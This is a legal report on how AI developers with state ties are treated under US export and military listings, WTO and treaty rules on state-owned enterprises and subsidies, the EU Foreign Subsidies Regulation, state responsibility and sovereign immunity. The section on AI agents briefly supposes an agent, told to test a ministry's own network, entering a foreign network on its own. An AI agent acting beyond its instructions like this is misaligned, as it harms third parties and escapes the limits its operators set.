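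Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, challenged its listing in court in 2021. BIS had listed it over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, and the company argued that Congress had not authorised listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, because the company had not shown the extreme error that such a claim requires. The court did not have to decide on the strength of BIS's evidence.

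The Pentagon has no comparable exemption for the 1260H list, so a judge can review its evidence. In the best-known cases, judges ruled against the Pentagon in 2021 and for it in 2025.

### Xiaomi and Luokung, 2021

Xiaomi, which makes phones and other electronics, won the first of these cases. The Pentagon had listed it in January 2021 under a 1999 law that section 1260H later replaced. The listing would have barred Americans from investing in the company, so the potential harm was large and immediate.

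The Pentagon based its case mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G networks and AI, and on a state award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received for contributing to Chinese socialism. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington blocked the listing in March 2021. He read "affiliated" to require effective control by another body, or common ownership or control. He found that the Pentagon had not shown this, because 5G and AI have many ordinary consumer uses and hundreds of other business people had received the same award.

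Contreras reached the same result in May for Luokung, a mapping and navigation company. The Pentagon had relied largely on Luokung's dealings with state-linked customers and the possible military uses of its technology. He concluded that selling to a state body did not make a company that body's affiliate.

Contreras accepted the principle that judges usually defer to officials on national security, but he doubted that urgent interests were at stake because the Pentagon had barely used the 1999 law for two decades. Both rulings were preliminary injunctions, which meant that the companies were likely to win but their cases were still undecided. The Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from its list in May, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning in that case.

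### Hesai and DJI, 2025

The companies that sued under section 1260H had a harder case to make. Congress had added the category of military-civil fusion contributor, which a company can fit without belonging to the army or taking orders from it. Under the original wording, research partnerships and projects also counted as affiliation with MIIT, the industry ministry. That makes it hard to argue that affiliation always requires control.

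In July 2025, Judge Paul Friedman of the same district court upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes lidar, the laser sensors that help vehicles detect objects. Friedman asked whether the Pentagon had "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judge might have decided differently. He accepted that technology with substantial military uses can contribute to China's defence industry even if the company sells it for civilian purposes.

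The Pentagon had also prepared better. After Hesai sued in 2024, officials removed it from the list, then relisted it that October with fuller reasons. A company that exposes weak evidence may therefore help the government write a stronger listing.

DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, lost its challenge to the Pentagon's listing in September 2025, although Friedman rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons, including its claim that the Communist Party owned or controlled the company. He upheld the listing because DJI had official status as a national technology centre, which brought subsidies and tax benefits, and because its drones had clear military uses. DJI's policy against using its drones in combat did not change the result.

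This makes the DJI case easy to misuse. It supports the claim that DJI meets the statutory definition of a Chinese military company, but it is evidence against the claim that the party controls DJI. A negotiator who wanted to know whether DJI could keep a promise without the government's approval would need other evidence.

DJI's case differs from Xiaomi's partly because of what the state gave each company. Lei's award was an honour, and the Pentagon did not show that it made Xiaomi an affiliate of the army or a ministry. DJI's status came with material support, which is relevant under section 1260H. The laws were also different, so the two rulings don't show that judges simply became more deferential between 2021 and 2025. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so in these cases they now defer mainly to the Pentagon's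 findings of fact and its judgements about national security.

### Appeals and the Alibaba case

Hesai and DJI both appealed. WilmerHale wrote in June 2026 that the Pentagon had so far successfully defended its use of section 1260H, and that several of the newly listed companies were considering lawsuits. Alibaba sued that month. Its October victory on the lobbyist issue did not decide whether the company belongs on the list.

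The Pentagon has changed its published reasons for the earlier listings. Its June 2026 entry for DJI cites affiliation with MIIT and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, as well as Single Champion status. The entry for Hesai cites an indirect affiliation with the army. Even if an appeals court rejected the evidence behind the original listings, the companies might still have to challenge the new reasons.

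Alibaba's strongest argument is that a regulator is not an affiliate. Contreras's narrow reading of "affiliated" would help Alibaba, but it was a reading of a different law. The Pentagon is likely to prefer the broader approach in section 1260H, especially if it has evidence of joint research. Kobes and colleagues say the Pentagon based Alibaba's listing partly on projects with MIIT, but the notice mentions only an affiliation. Any such project would have to appear in the evidence the Pentagon gives the court.

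Alibaba also has to defeat two separate grounds, the alleged SASAC affiliation and the military-civil fusion label. As DJI found, a company can disprove much of the case against it and still lose if one sufficient ground remains.

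## State-owned enterprises and public bodies in trade law

Trade officials classify companies to decide whether a cheap loan, discounted chips or low-cost computing power counts as state support. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, that depends on the status of the organisation providing the support, regardless of who owns the developer receiving it.

Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, a subsidy is a financial contribution by a government or "any public body" that benefits the recipient. The contribution can be a grant, a loan, an investment, an uncollected tax, or goods and services other than general infrastructure. A loan from a public body to a chipmaker at below the market rate is therefore a subsidy. The same loan from a private bank counts only if a government or public body entrusted or directed the bank to make it. Importing countries usually respond to subsidies for particular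 companies or industries with countervailing duties, which are extra tariffs that offset the subsidy.

These rules cover only part of the AI industry. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2560* (2022) notes that WTO disputes over foreign subsidies are limited to goods. A country can put a duty on imported servers or robots, but access to a model over the internet is normally a service, so there is no shipment on which to charge one.

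State support for computing power is also common outside China. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the European Commission expects each of its planned AI data centres to need at least €4–5 billion, and that EU law now allows public money to support them.

### The 2011 test for a public body

The leading WTO case, DS379, was about US duties on Chinese steel pipes, woven sacks and off-road tyres. The US Commerce Department had found that the manufacturers' suppliers of steel, rubber and petrochemicals were public bodies because the Chinese government owned most of their shares. A WTO panel agreed, holding that a public body is "any entity controlled by a government".

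The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, reversed that finding in 2011. It held that a company or agency is a public body only if it "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". The agreement calls both governments and public bodies "government", which suggested to the Appellate Body that they share essential features. The agreement also lets a public body direct a private company to provide a subsidy, which it could hardly do without some authority of its own.

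The clearest evidence that an entity has governmental authority is a law that grants it. Without such a law, investigators can show that the entity has carried out governmental functions over a sustained period. They can also show that the state has many formal means of controlling the entity and has made meaningful use of them. A majority shareholding alone does not prove governmental authority. What counts as a governmental function depends partly on the country's legal system.

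The United States lost on the state-owned suppliers because Commerce had relied mainly on ownership. It won on China's state-owned commercial banks because Commerce also had evidence that the government appointed their chief executives, that the Communist Party influenced the choice and that the banks lacked adequate risk management.

The same reasoning would apply to China Telecom, which the Pentagon says SASAC directly owns and controls. If its cloud subsidiary sold cheap computing power to a chipmaker, state ownership alone would not make the subsidiary a public body. An investigator would also need evidence such as a plan that assigned the subsidiary to allocate national computing capacity and records showing that it did so.

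### Later refinements in DS436 and DS437

In DS436, a 2014 case about US duties on Indian steel, the United States argued instead that a public body is an entity the government controls so closely that it can use the entity's resources as its own. The Appellate Body replied that such control is relevant evidence but does not define a public body. It told investigators to consider the entity's functions, its relationship with the government, and the country's legal and economic environment. They can therefore consider how far a government directs an industry as a whole.

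In DS437, China argued for a narrower test that would require investigators to show that an entity was performing a governmental function in the particular loan or sale under investigation. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this test in its 2019 report because the inquiry concerns the entity, and once an entity is a public body, all its conduct counts as the state's for this purpose. Requiring a link to each transaction would have made it harder to distinguish public bodies from private companies acting on government instructions.

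Suppose a state computing centre allocates research capacity under a national law and sells its spare capacity to start-ups. If the centre is a public body, its commercial sales also count as state contributions. The EU suggested that an entity with two clearly separate businesses might be public in only one of them, but this suggestion is hard to reconcile with a rule that covers all of an entity's conduct.

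### The US objection and the reply

US officials think the 2011 test lets state companies escape subsidy rules. WITA, a Washington trade association, reproduces the complaint that the test "favors non-market economies operating through SOEs" (state-owned enterprises). In August 2019, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) welcomed the rejection of China's reading in DS437 but called the Appellate Body's interpretation of "public body" erroneous. USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) charged more broadly that the Appellate Body had added to US obligations and reduced US rights.

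One member of the Appellate Body partly agreed. In a separate opinion, quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Separate Opinion in Today's Appellate Body Report* (2019), the member called the 2011 definition "the original mistake". The member argued that governmental authority was one way to identify a public body, but that the concept had to stay flexible.

Regulating for Globalization's *The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (2019) argues that a public body that sells goods must logically be a commercial enterprise. On that view, it is odd to require the body to have governmental authority. The Appellate Body had rejected a similar argument in 2011, saying that governments and companies can both make loans or sell goods, so the activity is not evidence of what kind of entity is doing it.

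The WTO Appellate Body's main reply was that a company does not escape the rules by being private. If a ministry orders a private chipmaker to sell processors at half price to chosen manufacturers, the discount is still a government contribution. The Appellate Body also warned that a broad definition of "public body" would let investigators apply the term to any company with a state connection, without checking whether the government had instructed it.

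This answer works well when the instruction is in writing. It is weaker when officials give instructions informally, because an investigator abroad is unlikely to find proof. But the finding on the Chinese banks shows that investigators can meet the 2011 test, and they have also been told to look at a country's economic environment, which gives them more evidence to use. The US objection is therefore stronger as a complaint that evidence is hard to collect than as a claim that the rules can't reach state companies.

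A new dispute might not settle the matter. In December 2019, the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals, after the United States blocked appointments. While it has no quorum, a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case without a final ruling.

### Two treaty definitions of a state-owned enterprise

Some newer trade agreements define state-owned enterprises in more detail. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Singapore, took its chapter on state-owned enterprises from the earlier Trans-Pacific Partnership. Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* contains that chapter. The International Trade Administration's *State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies* (2023) contains the equivalent chapter of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA).

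Under both agreements, the company must be "principally engaged in commercial activities" and meet at least one of the conditions in the other rows.

| Clause | CPTPP, chapter 17 | USMCA, chapter 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The state directly owns more than 50% | The state directly or indirectly owns more than 50% |
| Votes | The state controls more than 50% through ownership interests | The same, through direct or indirect interests |
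| Board | The state can appoint a majority | The same |
| Minority control | No clause | The state can control the company through any other ownership interest, including an indirect or minority one |

A government can avoid the CPTPP's share-ownership test by holding a developer through another company, since the test counts only direct ownership, though the tests for voting rights and board appointments may still apply. The USMCA also covers indirect holdings, but only if the state's companies own or control the next company at every level of the chain. An official therefore has to check the chain one company at a time, much as an exporter does under OFAC's 50% rule.

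The USMCA's clause on minority ownership treats an enterprise as state-owned if the state's ownership interest lets it "determine or direct important matters affecting the enterprise". These matters include major spending, share issues and mergers. Ordinary minority shareholder protections do not count, and CFIUS treats them the same way. A golden share that let officials decide a developer's investment plans could therefore make the developer a state-owned enterprise under the USMCA. The CPTPP has no equivalent clause.

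In Rice University's *Watch for trade deal's impact on state-owned businesses, says Baker Institute expert*, David Gantz says that many observers prefer the USMCA's "bright-line rules" to the WTO's vagueness. The clauses on shares, votes and the board are such rules, but the minority clause requires officials to weigh all the relevant facts case by case.

The commercial activity requirement excludes some developers with very close ties to a state. Both agreements define commercial activity as profit-oriented, and a USMCA footnote excludes companies that operate on a not-for-profit or cost-recovery basis. A government laboratory that gives its models away would therefore not be a state-owned enterprise, even if a ministry fully funded it.

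Neither agreement binds China, which applied to join the CPTPP in 2021 but is not a member. The CPTPP's definition also appears in other agreements, such as the UK's trade agreement with New Zealand, which repeats its three conditions.

### Duties and exemptions

A member government must make sure that its state-owned enterprises buy and sell on commercial terms, unless they are fulfilling a mandate to serve the public. The enterprises must also treat companies from other member countries no worse than domestic ones. A state-owned cloud company could still charge a foreign developer more or refuse to supply it, but only for a commercial reason.

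Governments must also avoid harming other members through "non-commercial assistance" to their state-owned enterprises, such as grants, or loans and services on better than market terms. Harm includes taking sales from a competitor or significantly undercutting its prices. The recipient must be a state-owned enterprise under this rule, but can be any company under the WTO agreement.

The rule has a large gap for AI developers because both agreements assume that a service a state-owned enterprise supplies in its own country causes no such harm. A state-owned developer could therefore receive free computing power and sell model access cheaply at home without breaking the rule. The USMCA also bans some forms of assistance outright, including certain rescues of insolvent companies. These bans apply only to companies that mainly produce or sell goods, so they cover a state-owned chipmaker but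 not a developer that sells access to its model.

Smaller companies are exempt from most of these duties. The threshold was initially 200 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, under the CPTPP and 175 million under the USMCA, or $280 million and $245 million at $1.40 per SDR. Officials adjust the thresholds for inflation every three years, so anyone applying the rules needs the current amounts.

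A state-owned company is exempt from the main CPTPP duties if its commercial revenue was below the threshold in any one of the previous three financial years. This favours fast-growing developers. A state-owned developer with revenue of 150 million, 400 million and 1.2 billion SDRs in successive years would still be exempt in the fourth year if the threshold had stayed at 200 million.

Both agreements also exempt companies owned by regional and local governments from many obligations, and each country has its own list of exemptions. A developer owned by a Canadian province can therefore have fewer obligations than one owned by the federal government.

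The disclosure rules are useful for classifying developers. Subject to the exemptions, each government must either give the other members a list of its state-owned enterprises or publish one online. If another member asks about a company and explains how it affects trade, the government must also disclose its combined shareholding and votes, any special shares or rights, and the government titles of any officials on the board. Outsiders seldom see this information for an unlisted company. But only member governments can request it, and they may have to keep the answers confidential.

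### Sovereign wealth funds

The CPTPP exempts sovereign wealth funds from most of its chapter on state-owned enterprises. To qualify, a fund must serve solely as an investment vehicle for state assets and must either belong to the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds or endorse the Santiago Principles, a set of voluntary standards for such funds. The rules on non-commercial assistance still apply if the fund provides the assistance or the government provides it through the fund.

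The exemption is for the fund, so a developer the fund controls can still be a state-owned enterprise. Singapore negotiated special terms for companies its fund controls. They are exempt from the rule on commercial terms, and the rule on assistance they give other state-owned enterprises generally applies only if the state has been directing them. Evidence of such direction includes the state or its fund appointing the chief executive or most of the board in the previous five years. According to the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2018), Malaysia obtained a two-year exemption from dispute settlement for companies that its fund Khazanah owns or controls.

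The USMCA has no general exemption for sovereign wealth funds. Like the CPTPP, it exempts independent pension funds, provided the government does not direct their investments.

### The EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation

The EU's 2022 regulation covers services and investments as well as goods. It lets the European Commission act against non-EU subsidies that distort competition in the EU, whether the company receiving them is public or private.

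Under the regulation, a contribution comes from a foreign state if it is provided by a government authority at any level, or by a public or private entity whose actions the Commission can attribute to the state. For public entities, the Commission considers the entity's characteristics and the country's legal and economic environment, including the government's role in the economy. This resembles the WTO's approach in DS436, but the regulation does not explicitly require the entity to have governmental authority. For private entities, the Commission considers "all relevant circumstances", which gives it wide discretion.

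Besides being attributable to a state, the contribution must give the recipient a benefit it could not have obtained on the market, be limited to certain companies or industries, and distort competition in the EU. According to the regulation, a subsidy of up to €4 million over three years is unlikely to distort competition.

The European Commission can examine a foreign subsidy for training a model even if the training takes place outside the EU. Its *Guidelines on the application of certain provisions of Regulation (EU) 2022/2560* (2026) give the example of a foreign grant for research outside the EU into technology that a company can use for services in the EU. The Commission would normally treat such a grant as improving the company's position in the EU market. A foreign state's grant to train a model outside the EU seems to fit this example if the developer sells access to the model in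 the EU.

In 2024, the European Commission applied the Foreign Subsidies Regulation to e&, a telecoms company from the United Arab Emirates that was buying parts of the European operator PPF Telecom. The Emirates Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, owns 60% of e&, according to Mobile World Live. Paul, Weiss' *FSR Update* reports that the Commission assessed a state guarantee to e& separately from grants, loans and other debt finance for the fund.

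The guarantee was implicit. Under Emirati law, ordinary bankruptcy rules applied to a state-owned company only if it had opted into them, and e& had not. BCLP's *The Commission publishes its first decision under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation* explains that the Commission concluded the authorities could be expected to rescue the company, and treated this as an unlimited guarantee. But the Commission did not treat a loan from state-owned banks as a subsidy, because they had lent on the same terms as private lenders.

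The Commission approved e&'s purchase on September 24, 2024, subject to ten-year commitments that it can extend by five years, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *First Merger Commitments Adopted Under the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation*. Paul, Weiss' *Constructive Remedies Accepted in the EU's First In-depth FSR Decision* (2024) reports that e& had to remove financial support for the merged business in the EU.

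The decision concerned telecoms, but the same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that state law protected from bankruptcy. The regulation also allows remedies that would suit a developer, such as licensing technology built with a subsidy, giving competitors access to subsidised research facilities or publishing research results. The Commission seems to intervene rarely. *EU Foreign Subsidies Report Offers Chance To Take Stock*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Dechert, calls the intervention rate reassuringly low but complains about the burden on companies before they notify a deal.

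### A developer with a 30% state shareholder

Hollin AI is an invented developer outside the EU that sells model access worldwide. An investment fund wholly owned by the national government holds 30% of its shares and appoints three of its seven directors. The founders hold the other 70% and appoint the other four directors. Every share has one vote, and the fund has only the usual investor protections.

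The fund also runs a data centre. It charges Hollin €10 million a year for computing power that costs €14 million to provide and that other suppliers would sell for €16 million. The law that created the fund requires it to allocate computing power to developers of national importance.

The benefit to Hollin is €6 million a year, not the fund's €4 million loss, because WTO and EU officials compare the price Hollin pays with the market price. If a glut of chips reduced the market price to €9 million, Hollin would receive no benefit, even though the fund would still be selling below cost.

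The table assumes that the country belongs to each trade agreement in turn.

| Regime | Status of the fund | Status of Hollin |
|---|---|---|
| WTO | Probably a public body, because a law gives it a governmental task | Private |
| CPTPP | State-owned, but it may not qualify for the sovereign wealth fund exemption | Not a state-owned enterprise |
| USMCA | State-owned, with no sovereign wealth fund exemption | Not a state-owned enterprise |
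| EU regulation | Probably a public entity whose actions count as the state's | A recipient, whatever its status |

Under WTO law, the fund is probably a public body because it has a legal duty to allocate computing power. Full state ownership alone would not make it one. If its only task were to earn a return, the case for treating it as a public body would be much weaker, and an investigator might have to show that a ministry had ordered the discount. Hollin has no governmental authority, so it is private. The discounted computing power is probably a subsidy, but other countries could not impose countervailing duties on access to Hollin's models, though they might be able to impose them on robots if Hollin sold any.

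**CPTPP.** Hollin meets none of the three conditions, because the fund has 30% of the shares and votes and three of the seven board seats. The rules on non-commercial assistance therefore don't apply to the discount. The fund itself might still have to sell on commercial terms if it counts as a state-owned enterprise. For that rule to apply, the fund would have to be mainly a commercial business and have revenue above the threshold. It may be unable to claim the exemption for sovereign wealth funds, because running a data centre is hard to describe as "solely" investing.

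**USMCA.** Only the minority clause might apply to Hollin. With four directors and 70% of the votes, the founders can outvote the fund, so the fund does not control the company through its shares. Hollin's dependence on cheap computing power doesn't change this, because control has to come from an ownership interest. The clause would probably apply if the fund's shares gave it the right to set Hollin's budget and approve major investments.

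Hollin's ownership makes no difference under the EU regulation. Its benefit over three years is €18 million, well above the €4 million threshold, and it uses the computing power for a service it sells in Europe. The Commission could open an investigation, but it would still have to show that the subsidy distorts competition.

If the fund gained the right to appoint a fourth director, Hollin would become a state-owned enterprise under both the CPTPP and the USMCA, assuming the fund's rights count as the state's. Other members could then challenge the discount if it harmed their companies outside Hollin's home market. The WTO and EU analyses of the discount would stay the same, because both depend on the fund's ties to the state.

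## State responsibility, immunity and liability for harm

If an AI developer's system causes harm abroad, lawyers ask whether the developer's conduct counts as an act of its home state and whether the people harmed can sue. Everything a ministry's laboratory does officially counts as the state's conduct, so the laboratory may be immune from suit. The conduct of a majority state-owned company usually does not count as the state's, and victims can often sue the company.

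### When conduct counts as the state's own

A state breaks international law when conduct that counts as its own violates an obligation it owes, usually to another state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual rules for attributing conduct to a state in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat the main rules on attribution as binding on all states.

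Under article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ is attributed to the state. Organs include any body that has that status in the state's own law. The rule covers everything an organ does in its official capacity, including commercial work, so a ministry's laboratory acts for the state when it sells chatbot subscriptions. Under article 7, this remains true even if its staff exceed their powers or ignore instructions.

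Article 5 covers other bodies, public or private, that the law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". Only what they do in that capacity counts as the state's conduct. The commission's example is a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. Similarly, a private developer that decided visa applications under a statute would act for the state in those decisions, but not in its advertising. Under WTO law, by contrast, all of a public body's conduct counts as the state's.

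Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when carrying out the conduct in question. If an intelligence agency hires a start-up to break into a foreign network, the state is responsible for the break-in even if it holds no shares in the start-up.

State ownership alone does not satisfy any of these articles. In its commentary, the International Law Commission presumes that a state-owned company is separate from the state, even if the state founded it. The company's conduct counts as the state's if the company was exercising public authority, or if the state used its shares or control to bring about the particular result.

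### How much control is enough

The standard for control under article 8 comes from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), decided by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose their targets. The ICJ held that this support did not make the contras' crimes acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. The United States was still responsible for what its own agents did, such as laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours.

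The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999). Its appeals chamber held that a state is responsible for an organised armed group if it has "overall control" of the group, meaning that it funds or equips the group and helps plan its military activity. Prosecutors did not have to show that the state had directed a particular crime. The tribunal needed the test to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which affected the charges that Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, could face.

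In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because it would make states responsible for conduct too loosely connected to them. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army money and other support, but Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed the massacre at Srebrenica, so the genocide was not Serbia's act. The ICJ added that a group can count as a state organ without having that status in law, but only if it depends completely on the state.

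The two tests could give different results for an AI developer. Suppose a government pays 80% of a private laboratory's costs and approves its annual plan, and the laboratory then breaks into a foreign power company's network. Under the ICJ's test, the government is responsible only if it ordered or directed that operation. Under *Tadić*, funding the laboratory and approving its plan might be enough. However, the tribunal designed its test for armed groups, and it is unclear how it would apply to a company.

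The best argument for the looser test, overall control, is that only the state and the developer would have the evidence needed to prove effective control. A government could pay a company to do its hacking and leave no written orders. But overall control would make a government responsible for decisions it knew nothing about. The ICJ's effective control test is the safer guide to current law, and the missing evidence is a reason to look at what else the state did wrong.

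AI agents complicate attribution further because they can do things that nobody told them to do. An agent is not a legal person, so lawyers would most naturally treat its actions as the conduct of whoever ran it. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party is generally not responsible if the party carries them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if the party ignored particular instructions. If a ministry asked a developer to test the ministry's own network and the agent entered a foreign one, the intrusion would probably not be the state's act, though it probably would be if ministry officials were directing the agent's session at the time.

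### A state's own duty to prevent harm

A state can also be responsible for failing to restrain a private developer, which lawyers call a breach of the duty of due diligence. The developer's conduct remains private, and the state answers for its own omission.

The leading case is *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The ICJ did not determine who laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Under the court's reasoning, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The court awarded Britain about £844,000, which Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

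*Trail Smelter*, an arbitration between the United States and Canada that ended in 1941, is closer to the case of a private developer. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded $78,000 for damage up to 1937 and ordered controls on the smelter. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and victims of an AI system could not count on a state to do the same.

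A state that breaches a duty to prevent harm may still owe the victim no compensation. In the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, but awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted it. A government that sought compensation for a neighbour's lax supervision of an AI developer could likewise have to prove that stricter supervision would have stopped the harm.

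In that case, the duty depended on how much influence Serbia had over the people committing the genocide. The ICJ was interpreting one convention, but the same reasoning would suit AI developers. A government with broad powers to give companies orders can do more to stop a dangerous system, so other states can reasonably expect more of it.

States disagree about whether they have a binding duty not to knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts involving computers. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed to this only as a voluntary norm. The UK said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific binding rule. A claim would be strongest if the home government had received a warning, had the power to shut the system down and did nothing.

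All of these claims belong to states. An injured company cannot normally bring one itself, so it has to persuade its government to act, usually after seeking a remedy in the courts of the responsible state. The ICJ can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

### Suing a state-owned developer in the United States

An injured person who sues in a national court instead may face a claim of immunity. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) of 1976, foreign states are immune unless an exception applies, and so is any "agency or instrumentality" of a foreign state. A developer has that status if it meets three conditions:

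- It is a separate legal person.
- A foreign state, or a political subdivision such as a province, owns a majority of its shares, or the developer is an "organ" of one.
- It is neither a US citizen nor created under the law of a third country.

The last condition matters for Chinese start-ups with offshore parents, because a Cayman Islands company could not be an instrumentality of China even if the Chinese government owned all of it.

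The Supreme Court narrowed the ownership condition in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). Banana workers from Latin America had sued over injuries from a pesticide, and two chemical companies claimed to be instrumentalities of Israel, which had owned them through other companies. The court held that the state must own a majority of the shares itself. It also held that the state must own them on the day the plaintiff files suit, so a developer that was state-owned at the time of an accident loses this protection if the state sells its shares before the suit.

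An indirectly owned developer can still argue that it is an organ of the state. Judges consider factors such as why the state created it, how closely officials supervise it and whether it has exclusive rights under national law. A state research institute is much more likely to succeed with this argument than a commercial start-up with a state investor.

Even an instrumentality loses its immunity if the claim is based on commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. Activity abroad can qualify if it has a direct effect in the United States. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court treated Argentina's bonds as commercial although the government had issued them to deal with a currency crisis. Selling access to an AI model would therefore be commercial even if a ministry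 did it to spread national technology.

By contrast, in *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Qatar's alleged hacking of an American fundraiser's emails was not commercial activity. The FSIA has another exception for injury and property damage in the United States, but many courts apply it only if the whole wrongful act took place there. In 2017, an American citizen in Maryland lost a suit accusing Ethiopia of putting spyware on his computer because the alleged spying had begun abroad.

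A private company that works for governments does not share their immunity. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, argued that it was covered by the immunity of the states that used its product to hack WhatsApp users. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2021 because NSO was neither a foreign state nor an instrumentality of one. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. Victims can therefore sue a private developer that runs a cyber operation for a ministry, even if they can't sue the ministry.

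### The narrower British immunity

English courts presume that a state-owned company is not immune. Under the State Immunity Act 1978, an entity that is distinct from the government's executive organs and can sue and be sued is a "separate entity". It is immune only if the claim concerns something it did in the exercise of sovereign authority and the state itself would have been immune. The definition does not depend on what percentage of the shares the state owns.

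*Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (1995) shows that a company can be immune for only part of a dispute. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the state-owned Iraqi Airways flew ten Kuwaiti aircraft to Iraq on the government's orders. The House of Lords held that the airline was immune for seizing the aircraft, but not for later using them as part of its own fleet. A state-owned developer would similarly be immune for an intrusion that was part of a military operation, but not for a fault in software it sells.

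A ministry's laboratory with no separate legal identity has the state's immunity, subject to exceptions. The exception for property damage covers only "tangible property" and requires an act or omission in the UK. Deleted files may not count as tangible property, so the victim of a destructive AI agent would be safer relying on the exception for commercial activity.

### Halkbank lost on immunity and paid nothing

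American prosecutors charged Halkbank in 2019 with helping Iran to evade US sanctions. The bank claimed immunity because Turkey owns most of it. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the FSIA doesn't protect state-owned companies from criminal prosecution, but sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether the common law does.

On October 22, 2024, the federal appeals court in New York held that the common law did not give the bank immunity either, according to Jones Day's *Second Circuit Denies Common-Law Sovereign Immunity for Foreign State-Owned Entities* (2024). The judges deferred to the government's decision to prosecute a state-owned company for commercial activity. A state-owned AI developer accused of smuggling chips would therefore have little chance of claiming immunity if the US government prosecuted it.

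In March 2026, however, the government agreed to defer the prosecution if Halkbank avoided transactions that benefit Iran and hired a monitor to check its compliance. The Cyprus Mail's *Turkey’s Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations* (2026) reported that the agreement involved no payments. On June 10, prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charges permanently. Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026) reported that they cited the agreement and US foreign policy interests, including efforts to free hostages and resolve the conflict in Gaza.

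The judge approved the dismissal a week later, after the monitor found no breaches, according to Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey’s Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026). The immunity rulings remain useful to prosecutors. But Halkbank's tie to the Turkish state probably helped it in the end, because Turkey had something to offer Washington that a private bank did not.

### Missouri's $24 billion judgment

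Missouri sued China and eight other Chinese defendants in 2020 over the COVID-19 pandemic. The case is useful here because the judges had to classify nine defendants with different ties to the Chinese state.

The trial judge dismissed Missouri's whole case against China on immunity grounds. The Eighth Circuit's *State of Missouri v. The People's Republic of China* (2024) revived one claim, that the defendants had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because it concerned commercial activity. The court classified Hubei province and the city of Wuhan as political subdivisions, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as agencies or instrumentalities. As Lawfare explains, the government controlled the two institutions closely enough to make them its organs. Courts would probably classify state AI laboratories with a similar structure the same way.

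The Chinese Communist Party also came under the FSIA, partly because Missouri's own complaint alleged that the party directed and controlled all the other defendants. Similarly, plaintiffs who sue an AI developer and claim that a government runs it may help the developer argue that it is immune.

None of the defendants appeared at trial, and in March 2025 the judge entered a default judgment of more than $24 billion. Missouri's expert had estimated more than $8 billion in lost tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, and the judge tripled that amount, as antitrust law provides. But Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) argues that Missouri will find it very hard to collect.

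One obstacle is *Bancec*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about a Cuban state bank. Under it, American judges presume that a state and its companies are separate legal persons, so a creditor of one can't normally take the assets of another. They make exceptions if the state controls a company so extensively that it is the state's agent, or if treating them as separate would cause fraud or injustice. In 2019 a creditor of Venezuela used the first exception to reach the assets of the state oil company, PDVSA. Unless an exception applies, a judgment against China does not let Missouri seize land or shares just because a Chinese company owns them.

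The FSIA also protects the state's own property. Missouri can seize China's property only if China used it for commercial activity in the United States and the claim is based on that activity. The claim here concerns hoarding masks, and as the blog notes, it is hard to imagine what property China used in the United States to do that. The rules are looser for agencies and instrumentalities, so it is easier to collect from a separately incorporated AI laboratory than from a ministry.

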